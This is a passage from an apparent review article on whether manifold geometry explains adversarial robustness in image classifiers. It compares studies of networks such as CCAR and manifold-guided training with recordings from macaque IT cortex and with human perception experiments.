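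For the most fragile networks, then, the high participation ratio is largely another sign that a small change to almost any noise image can move it into any class. This extends the usual finding about photographs to images that look like nothing. But dimension is a poor candidate for the cause of fragility, because the dimension estimate and the distance both reflect how far the samples had to move.

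The two-map example from the discussion of separability also shows, without any sampling, that a fragile network and a robust one can have manifolds of the same dimension. The fragile network computes $100x_2$ and confidently classifies an input as positive when $x_2$ is above some small value. The robust one computes $2x_3$ and does so when $x_3$ is above a larger value. Both sets of inputs fill half of the three-dimensional input space, so both are three-dimensional.

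The fall in dimension is also related to the features in the images. Salvatore and colleagues found that samples from fragile networks have equal power at all spatial frequencies, like white noise, while those from robust networks have more of their power at low frequencies, as natural photographs do. This difference alone lowers the participation ratio, because a few coarse gratings then account for most of the variance. If grey images 32 pixels wide had the $1/f^2$ power spectrum typical of photographs but were otherwise random, their participation ratio would be only about 70. The lower dimension and the shift towards coarse patterns are therefore partly two descriptions of the same change. Even for the most robust networks, the samples' main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

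#### An earlier study with the opposite trend

Two of the three researchers had contributed to earlier work that linked robustness to higher dimension. In *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) used the fact that two flat spaces generally meet if their dimensions add up to at least that of the space containing them, as a line and a plane do in three dimensions. They took a random flat slice of image space through a training image from outside the target class, then searched the slice for an image that the network assigned to the target class with 50% confidence. If the search begins to succeed in slices of $d^*$ dimensions, the class region has an effective dimension of about $D - d^*$, where $D$ is the dimension of image space (3,072 for CIFAR-10). For a standard CIFAR-10 network, every class had an effective dimension above 3,000, so fewer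 than 72 random directions were enough to reach any class.

Across many networks, those with higher-dimensional class regions were more robust to random noise and common kinds of image damage. Dimension also rose with more training data and fell when the researchers trained on random labels. Fort and colleagues did not test adversarial robustness, and they used a lower confidence threshold, so the two results don't strictly contradict each other. To resist random noise, a network may need a large region around each photograph in which its answer stays the same. But if higher dimension can accompany either more or less robustness, depending on the kind of robustness and the method of measurement, it is unlikely to explain either in general.

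### How the decision boundary surrounds an image

A more direct approach is to measure where the decision boundary lies. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) searched for the shortest perturbation of each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images that changed a network's answer. They then repeated the search for up to 50 directions, each at right angles to all the earlier ones. This method needs no confidence threshold and starts from photographs instead of noise.

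In ordinary networks, the boundary stayed close to the image in all 50 directions, and its distance grew slowly and smoothly from one direction to the next. It was also fairly close in most random directions between these 50. Adversarial examples are therefore not isolated points or thin spikes around an image. A single flat boundary couldn't produce this pattern, because a path at right angles to the shortest route would never reach it. Either the boundary bends, or the boundaries with several classes surround the image.

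Adversarial training moved the decision boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, a perturbation along the closest direction always fooled the ordinary ResNet-50 but left the adversarially trained one with 65.4% accuracy. Along the tenth direction, the ordinary network still failed every time, while the robust network kept 87.2% accuracy. An attacker therefore has many more effective directions to choose from in the ordinary network. The training method affected the boundary much more than the choice between ResNet-50 and a larger WideResNet.

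These results suggest that robust and fragile networks differ mainly in their distance to the decision boundary, rather than in its dimension. In a space of 3,072 dimensions, the boundary has 3,071, however robust the network is. Networks differ in how far the boundary is from ordinary images, how many directions reach it within a short distance, and how much it bends. Counting those directions preserves the useful part of the idea of high dimension and relates directly to what an attacker can do.

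Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong classes lay near each image. For eight of the ten classes, the adversarially trained ResNet-50 had a more even mix of neighbouring classes than the ordinary one. They take this as a sign that closeness in the robust network's image space corresponds less to similarity of meaning. In the larger network, the mix was more even for only six classes.

These comparisons can't show which difference between robust and fragile networks causes the robustness. Adversarial training changes distance, curvature, neighbouring classes and spatial frequencies at once, and none of the 18 networks had been trained specifically to lower the dimension of its perceptual manifolds.

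## Does imposing better manifold geometry make a network robust?

To show that geometry causes robustness, researchers have to change a network's manifolds and then attack the network. Shao, Ma and colleagues (2024) did this with manifolds measured in the human brain in *Probing Human Visual Robustness with Neurally-Guided Deep Neural Networks*. This May 2025 revision of their study of neural guidance adds three results about manifolds. Other researchers have trained networks without brain data to keep each class compact and apart from the rest.

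### Category manifolds in the human brain

*Human Visual Robustness Emerges from Manifold Disentanglement in the Ventral Visual Stream*, a conference talk by Shao, Zhou and Beck (2025), used the same 7-tesla brain scans as before. The researchers treated a region's responses to each category of photographs as a category manifold and measured these manifolds with Chung and colleagues' theory. The manifolds' radius and dimension decreased from early to late regions, and a flat boundary could separate them more easily.

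Noise in the scans could produce part of this trend, because TO had the cleanest recordings in the main participant. Noise spreads out the responses to every category without moving the categories' centres, so a noisier region has wider manifolds even if the underlying geometry is the same. Suppose half of the image-related variance lies between categories and half within them. If 43% of the total variance is signal, as in TO, the variance within categories, including noise, is 3.7 times the variance between them. If 30% is signal, as in the other regions, it is 5.7 times. The difference in noise alone would then make the manifolds in TO about 20% narrower relative to the distances between their centres. This might exaggerate the difference between TO and the other regions, but it can't explain a difference between V1 and LO, where the signal was about equally good.

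The measurements also concern categories, whereas the theory of untangling began with single objects. A region could group photographs of many cups well and still respond differently when one cup turns. Studies differ, too, on the geometry they find in the brain. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* attributes regional differences in classification accuracy to the distance between manifold centres, not to changes in the manifolds' dimension.

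### From correlation to manifold guidance

Networks also inherited these properties through neural guidance. Networks guided by later regions had more separable category manifolds, and the manifold properties predicted how much robustness the networks gained.

By itself, this is weak evidence about causes. Guidance from later regions also makes networks smoother and more inclined to classify by shape, so almost anything that changes steadily from V1 to TO will predict the gains. For example, in the work on spatial frequencies, a shift towards the human channel also tracked the gains closely, but networks trained to prefer that channel became easier to attack.

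Shao and colleagues therefore tried to transfer the geometry alone, with a method they call manifold guidance. It aligns the network with the brain at the level of whole categories, so the network's responses to pictures of pandas have to match the brain's as a group, whereas ordinary neural guidance requires a match for each photograph.

The resulting networks were more robust, and guidance from later regions again helped more than guidance from earlier ones. This is the best evidence so far for the geometric account. The manifolds came from responses to ordinary photographs, so the training did not build in resistance to perturbations. No one chose which features the networks should use, either.

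Shao and colleagues say the manifold-guided networks reproduce the hierarchy of gains "qualitatively", meaning that the order of the regions matches but the size of the gains may not. As a made-up example, suppose neural guidance from V1, V4 and TO raised accuracy under attack by 5, 10 and 20 percentage points, and manifold guidance raised it by 1, 2 and 4. The order would be the same, but four-fifths of the benefit would depend on something that manifold guidance leaves out, such as the differences between individual pandas. The paper accordingly attributes the ventral stream's contribution only "in part" to more separable manifolds.

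The conference talk went further, presenting the results as compelling evidence that human robustness arises from untangled category manifolds. But the experiment tests whether the brain's geometry helps a network, and human robustness may also depend on other properties of the visual system. Shao's (2025) dissertation from later that year, *Evaluating ventral visual stream contributions to human visual robustness*, treats manifold separability and spatial frequency as complementary ways to investigate what makes the ventral stream's representations useful.

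### Separability or something else in the manifolds?

A set of category manifolds has other geometric properties besides separability. One is the arrangement of their centres, where pandas may lie closer to bears than to trucks. Another is the shape of each manifold, which extends further in some directions than in others, perhaps because pictures of pandas differ more in pose than in colour. Manifold guidance could protect a network through separability or either of these other properties.

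The shuffled controls from the original guidance experiments support the conclusion of Shao and colleagues that the gains come from information in the brain's responses. They don't show which information matters, because shuffling destroyed both the category manifolds and the match between individual pictures and responses.

A better control would change separability while keeping the rest of the geometry, or the reverse. One option is to swap the manifolds between categories, so that the network has to place pandas where the brain places trucks, and trucks where it places teapots. Each category still has its own compact target, and manifold capacity doesn't change at all, because it depends on the set of manifolds and not on their names. Only the correspondence between the brain's geometry and the content of the images is lost. Another option is to stretch or shrink each manifold around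 its centre until its region is as separable as a different one:

| Target manifolds | Separability | Layout of the centres | Gain if separability is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| TO, unchanged | High | TO's | Large |
| TO, swapped between categories | High | TO's, but with the wrong categories | Large |
| TO, expanded to V1's separability | Low | TO's | Small |
| V1, shrunk to TO's separability | High | V1's | Large |

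If the swapped manifolds gave no benefit, proponents of the geometric account would need to explain why it matters where each category is placed. If the shrunken V1 manifolds worked as well as TO's, separability would look like the source of the benefit, and engineers would not need the brain scans.

Existing results make that last outcome unlikely. Su and colleagues found that ordinary networks were still easy to attack after neural collapse, which is the extreme case of manifold shrinking. So if manifold guidance works, the brain's manifolds probably contribute something beyond compactness.

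The spread within each category may matter. To reproduce how responses vary from one panda to another, a network may have to represent properties such as pose and overall shape, which a small perturbation can hardly change. A network that only has to tell pandas from trucks can ignore those properties and rely on faint texture. In that case, manifold guidance would work partly by changing the network's features, even though nobody selected them. Comparing the network's shape bias and the spatial frequencies it uses before and after manifold guidance could help show whether this happens.

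### Compact classes without brain data

If separability is enough, the most direct approach is to reward it during training. *Adversarial Defense by Restricting the Hidden Space of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) was an early attempt. Its reasoning is that small perturbations of one image can produce a range of outputs, and attacks are easier when the ranges for images of different classes overlap. It therefore adds a second loss to the usual classification loss to keep the classes apart inside the network. *3D-ANC* (2025) applies a similar idea to 3D scans of objects and tries to spread the class centres at equal angles, as in neural collapse.

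*Task-Relevant Covariance from Manifold Capacity Theory Improves Robustness in Deep Networks* uses manifold capacity theory to find the directions that matter most for telling classes apart. Scaling a network's responses along those directions improved accuracy in simulations where the test data differed from the training data. Resisting an attacker is a different problem, because an attacker searches for the worst change to each image.

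#### Training one layer at a time

Ren, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric origin of adversarial vulnerability in deep learning*, controlled the geometry of every hidden layer. Their network has three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. They trained the first layer, froze it, trained the second, and so on, then added a final readout. Each layer minimises

$$\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \left|\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}} - r\right|$$

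Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, which Ren and colleagues compute with a fixed random readout, and $\beta$ is its weight. The second term compares the squared distances between responses to images of different classes with those between images of the same class, and pulls their ratio towards a target $r$. (The printed formulas use total distances, but the targets make sense only for averages. With ten equally common classes, about nine in ten pairs come from different classes, so the ratio of totals would be around 9 even if the classes were completely mixed.)

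The term penalises a ratio above the target as well as one below it, so it doesn't make classes as compact as possible. If the classes are equally spread out, with a mean squared distance $v$ from their centres, and the centres are a distance $\Delta$ apart, then

$$\frac{d_{\text{between}}}{d_{\text{within}}} = 1 + \frac{\Delta^2}{2v}$$

For one network trained on handwritten digits, the targets were 1.8, 1.05 and 2.62 in the three layers. The last layer's target of 2.62 puts the centres about 1.8 times as far apart as a response typically is from its own centre, which is far from neural collapse.

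Ren and colleagues tested the method on MNIST digits and on CIFAR-10 images reduced to 28-by-28-pixel greyscale. They perturbed the images with random Gaussian noise and with FGSM, which amounts to a single PGD step as large as the whole budget. As the perturbations grew, accuracy fell more slowly than in a normally trained network of the same design, and readouts from deeper layers were more robust than those from shallower ones. They show these results as curves and don't give numerical robust accuracies.

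These tests are too weak to establish robustness. Gaussian noise is random rather than chosen to cause errors, so it isn't an attack. FGSM uses only the gradient at the original image, so it can miss perturbations that PGD would find in several smaller steps. The network's tanh units can also make attacks less effective, because their output flattens near −1 and +1, which can shrink the gradient an attack relies on. PGD with several starting points, followed by AutoAttack, would be a much better test.

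The comparison also changes two things at once. The new network was trained layer by layer with the geometric term, while the baseline's layers were trained together without it. Training a network layer by layer with only the classification loss would show how much the geometric term contributes. The robustness curves also use the best settings found for each layer, which may overstate the method's robustness.

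Ren and colleagues also measured how quickly the variance of the responses falls off across directions, the property that Kong and colleagues had compared with V1. In theory, a steeper decline goes with a smoother representation. In the network's later directions of variation, the exponent of the decline fell from 3.57 in the first layer to 2.11 in the third. All the values are well above 1, which is consistent with the claim that the responses are smooth. But the deepest layer had the least steep decline and the greatest robustness, so smoothness measured this way doesn't explain why robustness improved with depth.

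#### A separate block of units for each class

A more recent experiment included a stronger attack. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Class-Conditional Activation Regularization (CCAR)*, reserved a separate block of units for each class in the layer before the decision. In a ResNet-18 with 512 units and 100 classes, each class gets 5 units and the remaining 12 belong to none. For an image of class $y$, training adds a penalty on activity outside that class's block:

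$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCAR}} = \frac{1}{|O_y|}\sum_{j\in O_y} h_j^2$$

Here $h_j$ is the response of unit $j$, and $O_y$ is the set of 507 units that should not respond to images of class $y$. If the penalty works perfectly, the responses to different classes are perpendicular. Units within a block can still respond in different combinations, so the responses to images of one class need not collapse to a point.

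CCAR changed the geometry. On CIFAR-100, Samanta and colleagues measured a Fisher ratio (the variance between class centres divided by the variance within classes) of 2.44 with the penalty and 0.77 without it. Most classes also formed tighter clusters on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The networks lost no accuracy on unaltered images, and wrong labels affected them much less. With 90% label noise on CIFAR-100, a linear readout reached 74.2% accuracy with CCAR and 52.7% with ordinary training.

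For attacks, Samanta and colleagues used the 100-class ImageNet, with $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They present the results as plots without exact accuracies:

| Test | CCAR compared with ordinary training |
|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | Better |
| FGSM, one step | Better |
| PGD, 20 steps | About the same |

The advantage disappeared under 20-step PGD, the only strong attack. Each step was a quarter of the budget, so 20 steps were ample to explore the permitted range. Ordinary networks usually keep little or no accuracy under such attacks, so doing no better than one is a poor result for a method meant to produce robustness. Samanta and colleagues suggest that the geometry they impose doesn't change the local curvature enough to resist a multi-step attack.

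This negative result doesn't depend on AutoAttack figures, since a stronger attack could only lower the network's accuracy further. A small benefit could still exist at budgets below 2/255, where ordinary networks retain more of their accuracy. Some of Shao and colleagues' comparisons between guided networks used budgets that small, so testing CCAR there would make the two approaches easier to compare.

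### Why the wider margin didn't help

Samanta and colleagues offer a proof that their geometry protects a network. Suppose the response $h$ to an image lies entirely in its own class's block, and the readout weights $w_k$ for every class use only that class's block. A change $\delta_h$ to the response then can't alter the decision if

$$\|\delta_h\|_2 \;<\; \min_{k\neq y}\frac{w_y\cdot h}{\|w_y-w_k\|_2}$$

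The proof is sound under these assumptions, but $\delta_h$ is a change to the response, while an attacker changes the image. The right-hand side is the margin $\gamma$ from the earlier argument about separability. Guaranteeing robustness in image space requires dividing it by $L$, the largest factor by which the network can stretch distances. The CCAR penalty doesn't limit $L$, so the network may learn perpendicular classes and still turn a small perturbation of the image into a large movement between them, as the fragile network does in the two-map example.

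The geometry does help explain the better results with noise. If a random disturbance spreads evenly over all 512 units, only about 1% of its squared length, or about a tenth of its length, falls in any rival class's five units. An attacker can instead search for a perturbation that activates one rival's five units. Adding more units therefore reduces the effect of random noise but doesn't necessarily make the attacker's search harder.

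Ren and colleagues' loss has the same gap, because it uses only the training images and does not limit how far the response to a perturbed image can move. Other researchers now treat the link between compact classes and robustness as a hypothesis to test. For this reason, *CÆNL* (2026), which also adds a loss to shape representations, measures robustness and compactness separately.

Adversarial training and the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues address this missing factor. Neural guidance seems to affect it too, since it makes networks smoother. In 2024, Shao and colleagues argued that a good final representation should naturally produce this smoothness, but CCAR is a counterexample if its clean classes really do come from an unstable mapping. Measuring smoothness in manifold-guided networks and attacking them with AutoAttack would show whether the brain's manifolds limit stretching in a way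 that CCAR's blocks do not.

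## Is the ventral stream robust, and is it built to separate categories?

The geometric account assumes that the ventral stream makes objects linearly separable, and that this separation stops small perturbations from changing what people and monkeys recognise. Researchers can test both assumptions with electrode recordings in monkeys, brain scans and experiments on people.

### Reading objects from IT

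To test separability, researchers record from many neurons, train a linear readout on some of the responses and score it on the rest. These readouts generally score higher on IT than on earlier areas. Rust and DiCarlo reported in 2010 that selectivity and tolerance increase from V4 to IT. In 2015 Majaj and colleagues found that learned weighted sums of IT firing rates accurately predict how well people recognise objects.

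*Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* (Cadieu, Hong and colleagues, 2014) used a hard version of the task. Each of its 1,960 computer-generated pictures showed one of 49 objects, from seven categories such as cars, faces and fruit, in front of an unrelated background. The object varied up to fourfold in size and could appear anywhere in the picture, at any angle. Two macaques saw each picture for a tenth of a second, 47 times on average, while electrodes recorded from 168 sites in IT and 128 in V4, each site usually picking up several neighbouring neurons. Simple models of V1 and V2 scored near chance on these pictures, even with classifiers that could draw curved boundaries. The pictures therefore require the kind of processing that the later ventral stream is supposed to do.

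When Cadieu and colleagues equalised the number of units and the amount of noise, the best deep networks of the time separated object categories as well as IT did. This was also true when they used linear classifiers. The result is awkward for the geometric account because two of these networks were trained on ordinary labelled photographs, and networks trained that way are easy to attack. If IT is robust, its advantage over them must come from something that a test of separability on ordinary images doesn't measure.

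IT's tolerance to changes of view also has limits. Ratan Murty and Arun (2017), in *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons*, recorded 127 neurons in two monkeys and trained a linear classifier to identify ten objects from a single view of each. They tested it on the same objects after a change in size, a shift, a rotation in the image plane, or a rotation in depth. To compare the four fairly, they made each change alter the pixels by the same total amount.

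The classifier beat chance (10%) in every condition, but it was less accurate after large rotations (about 40 degrees) and turns (75 degrees) than after equivalent changes of size and position. Likewise, about 42% of individual neurons kept their preferences among the objects after a large change of size or position, but only 28% did after a large rotation or turn. These results show that a readout learned from one view of an object doesn't automatically work for all the others. The manifolds aren't necessarily tangled, though, since a readout trained on many views might have separated them.

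### Separated, but not squeezed flat

Kuoch, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Probing Biological and Artificial Neural Networks with Task-dependent Neural Manifolds*, measured manifold capacity in V4 and IT, using similar pictures of 64 objects in eight categories. Capacity rose from V4 to IT, while the manifolds' radius and dimension fell. It rose even though the manifolds' centres became more correlated, which by itself would lower capacity.

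They compared the recordings with ten ResNet-50 networks, three trained with category labels and seven without. Both kinds showed the same trends from layer to layer, but the networks trained with labels shrank their manifolds further and reached a higher capacity. IT's final values were closer to those of the networks trained without labels. So IT separates categories, but less strongly than a network trained only to do that.

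The networks trained without labels also kept the manifolds of different categories more closely aligned. If enlarging a bear and enlarging an apple move the responses in the same direction, a single weighted sum of those responses can estimate the size of both. Kuoch and colleagues call this disentangling, although it doesn't require a separate axis for each property. They found that errors in reading out properties like size tended to be smaller when alignment was stronger. The relative orientations of the macaque's manifolds were also closer to those in the networks trained without labels than to those in the other networks.

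This matches DiCarlo and Cox's picture of sheets stacked with their edges aligned better than it matches neural collapse. It also suggests that recognising categories is only one use of IT's responses, though, as Kuoch and colleagues point out, it does not show that the brain learns without labels.

### Manifold signal-to-noise ratio

At the 2025 meeting of the Vision Sciences Society, Colin Conwell and Michael Bonner went further and argued that the ventral stream is more like a bank of features than an optimal classifier. They based this on the manifold signal-to-noise ratio, a measure from Sorscher and colleagues' theory of learning new categories from a few examples.

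Suppose a learner sees $m$ pictures of each of two new animals. The simplest linear classifier averages the responses to each animal and puts a flat boundary halfway between the averages. *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* gives the ratio that predicts how often this classifier will get new pictures of the first animal right:

$$\mathrm{SNR}(m) = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{S + B/m}{\sqrt{\left(1/D + N_b + N_{ab}\right)/m + N_a}}$$

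The signal $S$ is the squared distance between the centres of the two manifolds, divided by the squared radius of the first. $B$ is zero if the manifolds are equally large. $D$ is the first manifold's dimension, measured by the participation ratio. $N_a$ and $N_b$ measure how far each manifold spreads along the line between the centres, where spread causes the most confusion, and $N_{ab}$ measures how much the two manifolds vary in the same directions. The expected error rate is $\Phi(-\mathrm{SNR})$, where $\Phi$ is again the area under the standard normal curve. "Noise" here means the differences between pictures of one category, not the random variability of neurons.

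Take two round manifolds of equal size that spread over the same $D$ directions, with their centres one radius apart. Then $S = 1$, $B = 0$ and the three overlap terms each equal $1/D$. With five examples of each animal, the results are:

| Dimension $D$ | Signal-to-noise ratio | Expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25 | 10.6% |
| 40 | 2.5 | 0.6% |

A higher dimension helps because it spreads the same total variation over more directions, leaving less of it along the line between the centres. But by Chung and colleagues' formula for large manifolds, raising the dimension from 10 to 40 cuts capacity to a quarter. A system that has to store as many categories as possible should therefore compress its manifolds, but one that has to learn new categories quickly may do better to let them vary in many directions.

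### A classifier or a bank of features?

Conwell and Bonner calculated 21 geometric measures for more than 1,200 networks, then tested which ones predicted how well a network matched the responses of human occipitotemporal cortex, which contains the later ventral stream. The signal-to-noise ratio was a better predictor than capacity, dimension or the network's accuracy at recognising objects. This held for pictures of objects and scenes, and for networks trained with and without labels. Another abstract on this work, *Model manifold analysis suggests the human visual brain is less like an optimal classifier*, reports the same conclusion from 117 networks and 12 measures.

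If they are right, the ventral stream supplies features, and other brain areas combine them into whatever judgement a task requires. An earlier paper, *Geometric properties of object manifolds in neural network models of visual cortex* (Bonner, Elmoznino and Conwell, 2024), also supports this view. Among 492 networks, the best models of visual cortex had high-dimensional but well-separated manifolds, so they kept a lot of information about the differences between pictures of the same category.

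These results count against the idea that the ventral stream maximises capacity, but not against the idea that it makes categories separable. The signal-to-noise ratio also measures how well a flat boundary separates categories, but it does so for a boundary learned from a few examples, which capacity doesn't take into account. The evidence is also indirect, because the researchers measured the geometry of networks, not of the brain. A network with many varied features may match brain scans well partly because it gives researchers more features to predict them from.

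*Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex* measured the brain more directly, using scans of eight people from the Natural Scenes Dataset. Most of the results come from a network trained to predict the scans, which removes much of the noise. The signal-to-noise ratio rose across V1, V2 and V3 because the manifolds' centres moved apart, and then barely increased. The distance between centres still varied across later regions, but changes in the manifolds' dimension mostly cancelled the effect on the ratio.

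The plateau makes this ratio a poor explanation for why neural guidance helps, since guidance from LO and other later regions protected networks better than guidance from V4. The plateau also fits poorly with *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, which reports that learning from a few examples improves from V1 to V4 and again from V4 to IT.

Researchers do not agree on dimension either. In the human scans, no manifold had a dimension above 30, and the average in LO was about 4. Each voxel blends the activity of many neurons, which probably makes the manifolds look simpler than they are. In macaque recordings, Sorscher and colleagues found that dimension rises from V4 to IT, while Kuoch and colleagues found that it falls. Both may be correct, because the participation ratio counts all the directions in which responses vary, while the dimension in capacity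 theory counts only those that matter for placing a boundary.

Like capacity, the signal-to-noise ratio doesn't measure robustness, because it uses only responses to ordinary images. To learn whether the ventral stream is robust, researchers have to record its responses to perturbed images.

### How sensitive are IT neurons?

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, did this with 21 recording sites in the IT cortex of a monkey. They defined a site's sensitivity as the largest change in its response that a perturbation within an $\ell_2$ budget $\epsilon$ can cause, averaged over images and divided by the normal spread of its responses:

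$$\tilde{s}_i(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma_i}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_2 < \epsilon} |r_i(x) - r_i(x+\delta)|\right]$$

Here $r_i(x)$ is the response of site $i$ to image $x$, and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its responses to many unaltered images. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ puts neurons and network units on the same scale.

The researchers could not compute gradients through a monkey's brain, so they computed them through a model of it. They started with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 whose units they had linked to the 21 sites at random. They used PGD to find perturbations that changed each site's response in this model, then showed the monkey the perturbed images. They then fitted the model to the monkey's responses, designed new perturbations with it, and repeated the cycle over six days. Between the second and sixth days, the effect of perturbations with a budget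 of 1 grew 2.7-fold.

The IT sites were about ten times less sensitive than units in an ordinary ResNet-50's last layer before the decision, but slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. The true gap between the IT sites and the adversarially trained networks can only be larger, because the attacks on the networks used exact gradients and those on the monkey used an imperfect model.

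One site responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs, but a perturbation of length 2.5 made its response to dogs equally strong. Across 17 sites, this kind of change took an average length of 4.0. With a length of 10, pictures from a site's least preferred category drove it to 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for its preferred category. The perturbed pictures usually didn't resemble that preferred category.

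Even perturbations of length 1 had measurable effects, although turning a single black pixel white takes a length of 1.73. Fifty online participants could hardly detect perturbations this small. When they judged whether two pictures were identical, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox, since primate vision seems robust but its neurons are not. They suggest that either object recognition in primates is less robust than people think, or the IT population or a later brain area corrects the errors. The experiment could not show which explanation is right because the monkey only had to look at the pictures, not identify them.

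### Can fragile neurons make a robust population?

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that there is no paradox. There would be one only if IT coded categories sparsely, so that recognising a dog depended on a few "dog" neurons. If recognition depends on the whole population, robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for robust vision.

The algebra of a linear readout bears them out. If a perturbation changes the responses by $\Delta r$, and $w$ is a set of readout weights scaled to a length of 1, the population moves towards the decision boundary by

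$$w\cdot\Delta r = \sum_i w_i\,\Delta r_i$$

A robust readout can use fragile neurons. Suppose $c$ is a stable cue to the category and $n$ is a pattern that an attacker can easily change. One neuron computes $c + 10n$ and another computes $c - 10n$. Changing $n$ by 0.1 changes each neuron's output by 1, but a readout that averages the two outputs still gives $c$.

The reverse can happen with many neurons. Suppose a readout gives 10,000 neurons equal weights of 0.01 each, and the average responses to dogs and cats differ by 0.1 standard deviations in every neuron. The distance between the two averages is then 10, and the boundary lies 5 from each. Shifting one neuron by 3 standard deviations moves the population only 0.03 towards the boundary, but shifting every neuron by 0.05 standard deviations towards the boundary moves the population by 5, enough to reach it. These neurons would therefore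 look very stable in an experiment that attacks one site at a time, even though the population is fragile.

So the robustness of IT as a whole depends on how far a perturbation can move its responses along the particular direction that the rest of the brain reads out, not on how sensitive single sites are.

Robustness also depends on the readout. In the two-neuron example, the brain has to learn to average the neurons, which cancels $n$. It can learn this from ordinary experience if $n$ varies independently of the category. But if $n$ also helps to predict the category, a readout trained only for accuracy will use it, just as ordinary networks use non-robust features. So a readout can separate ordinary responses well without being robust, even if a robust readout of the same neurons exists. The readout matters even more on the feature-bank view, because classification happens after the ventral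 stream and different tasks may use different readouts.

Neural noise may also hide small shifts, as it did in the VOne models, but a readout that sums over many neurons averages out any noise they don't share.

### Steering several sites at once

An error-correcting population would defend well against attackers who could only disturb neurons at random. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could push several sites in a chosen pattern. They recorded from groups of about ten IT sites in three monkeys and again used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to design the perturbations.

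They measured the results in standard deviations of the population's responses to natural images, so about four units cover a site's normal range. On average, the perturbations moved the population 2.7 units in the chosen direction, which was 2.6 times the typical unintended movement in each of the other directions. A group of ten sites has nine other directions, so the total unintended movement was still about as large as the intended movement. As a demonstration, the researchers made the responses of six sites trace the MIT logo, one column at a time, while the monkey looked at sequences of views from everyday scenes.

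The perturbations look nearly invisible in the published examples. But the method limits side effects on other sites and doesn't limit how much the pixels change, so the results don't measure robustness at a fixed perturbation size.

IT activity was much easier to shift in some directions than in others. The model predicted average shifts of about 4 to 10 units, depending on the direction. It overestimated the real shifts but ranked the directions fairly well. This suggests how IT could be sensitive to perturbations while recognition stays stable. Activity may be hard to shift along the directions that the brain uses to identify objects, while shifts along the easier directions may have little effect on perception. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that many IT states correspond to the same percept.

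They did not test it, since their monkeys only had to keep their eyes on a dot. The groups of neurons were also tiny compared with the roughly 10 million in IT. At least some changes in this part of the brain do affect behaviour. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) reports that model-guided electrical stimulation of high-level visual cortex can shift what monkeys do in a visual task.

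### Which perturbations move IT?

All the attacks on IT described so far used adversarially trained networks. Prince, Wang and colleagues tested whether an ordinary network would work as well in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons* (2025). They recorded from face-selective parts of IT in two macaques and fitted an ordinary and a robust ResNet-50 to the neurons' responses to 800 photographs. The two networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

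The researchers then used each network to alter ten pictures in 11 steps, from the version predicted to suppress a site most to the one predicted to excite it most. In the first monkey, the predicted and actual responses of five sites correlated at 0.86 for the robust network and 0.47 for the ordinary one. In the second monkey, the correlations were 0.71 and 0.31. The robust network mainly altered the contours of faces, while the ordinary one altered local texture such as hair and fur. When the researchers made images on which the networks disagreed, only the robust network's predictions correlated positively with the actual responses. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025), an abstract on related experiments, reports that an adversarially trained vision transformer also controlled IT neurons as intended.

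Prince and colleagues followed this with a larger evaluation in 2026. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) summarises its results and explains why a network can predict neural responses well but control them poorly. Networks that failed at control tended to change high spatial frequencies in images, to which the neurons responded less. But some of these networks could still predict which images made by other networks would control the neurons.

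They attribute this to natural images varying little at high frequencies, which lets a model give fine detail far too much weight without making noticeably worse predictions. Suppose a neuron responds only to a coarse feature with a standard deviation of 10, and the fitted model also includes an independent fine feature with a standard deviation of 1, giving it three times the weight of the coarse one. The model's predictions still correlate with the neuron's responses at 0.96. But a perturbation designed using the model mostly changes the fine feature, and less than a third of its length lies along the coarse feature, the only one that affects the neuron.

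This gives the feature-based account some support from the brain. IT does respond to some small perturbations, but only weakly to the fine patterns that ordinary networks use. The perturbations that change its activity look more like changes in shape. The geometric account can accommodate this only if it explains why the ventral stream suppresses those fine patterns in particular.

### Perturbations that change what people see

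People are not immune to small changes either. Guo and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues used several ordinary networks at once to make perturbations that misled both networks and people who saw the pictures very briefly. But the $\ell_\infty$ budget was 32/255, eight times the usual ImageNet limit, and it allowed an $\ell_2$ length of up to 48.7. With an $\ell_2$ budget above about 20, an attacker can paste part of another object into the picture without using a network. Misleading people with perturbations that large is therefore little evidence of hidden weaknesses in human vision.

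The 2023 experiments by Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo are more informative because they compared perturbations of the same size. At an $\ell_2$ budget of 30, perturbations made with an ordinary network barely affected people, while those made with adversarially trained networks could steer people towards a category the researchers had chosen. Although a budget of 30 is large enough to allow some pasting, the contrast shows that the direction of a perturbation matters as well as its size.

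Part of the apparent gap in robustness between people and networks therefore comes from using attacks made for ordinary networks, which exploit weaknesses that people mostly do not share. Perturbations made with better models of human vision work better on people, as the improving attacks on the monkey's IT cortex also suggest. Human vision is still much more robust than an ordinary network, which fails at budgets far below 30. But its advantage over adversarially trained networks is less certain, because no available model is accurate enough for us to find the worst perturbation for a person.

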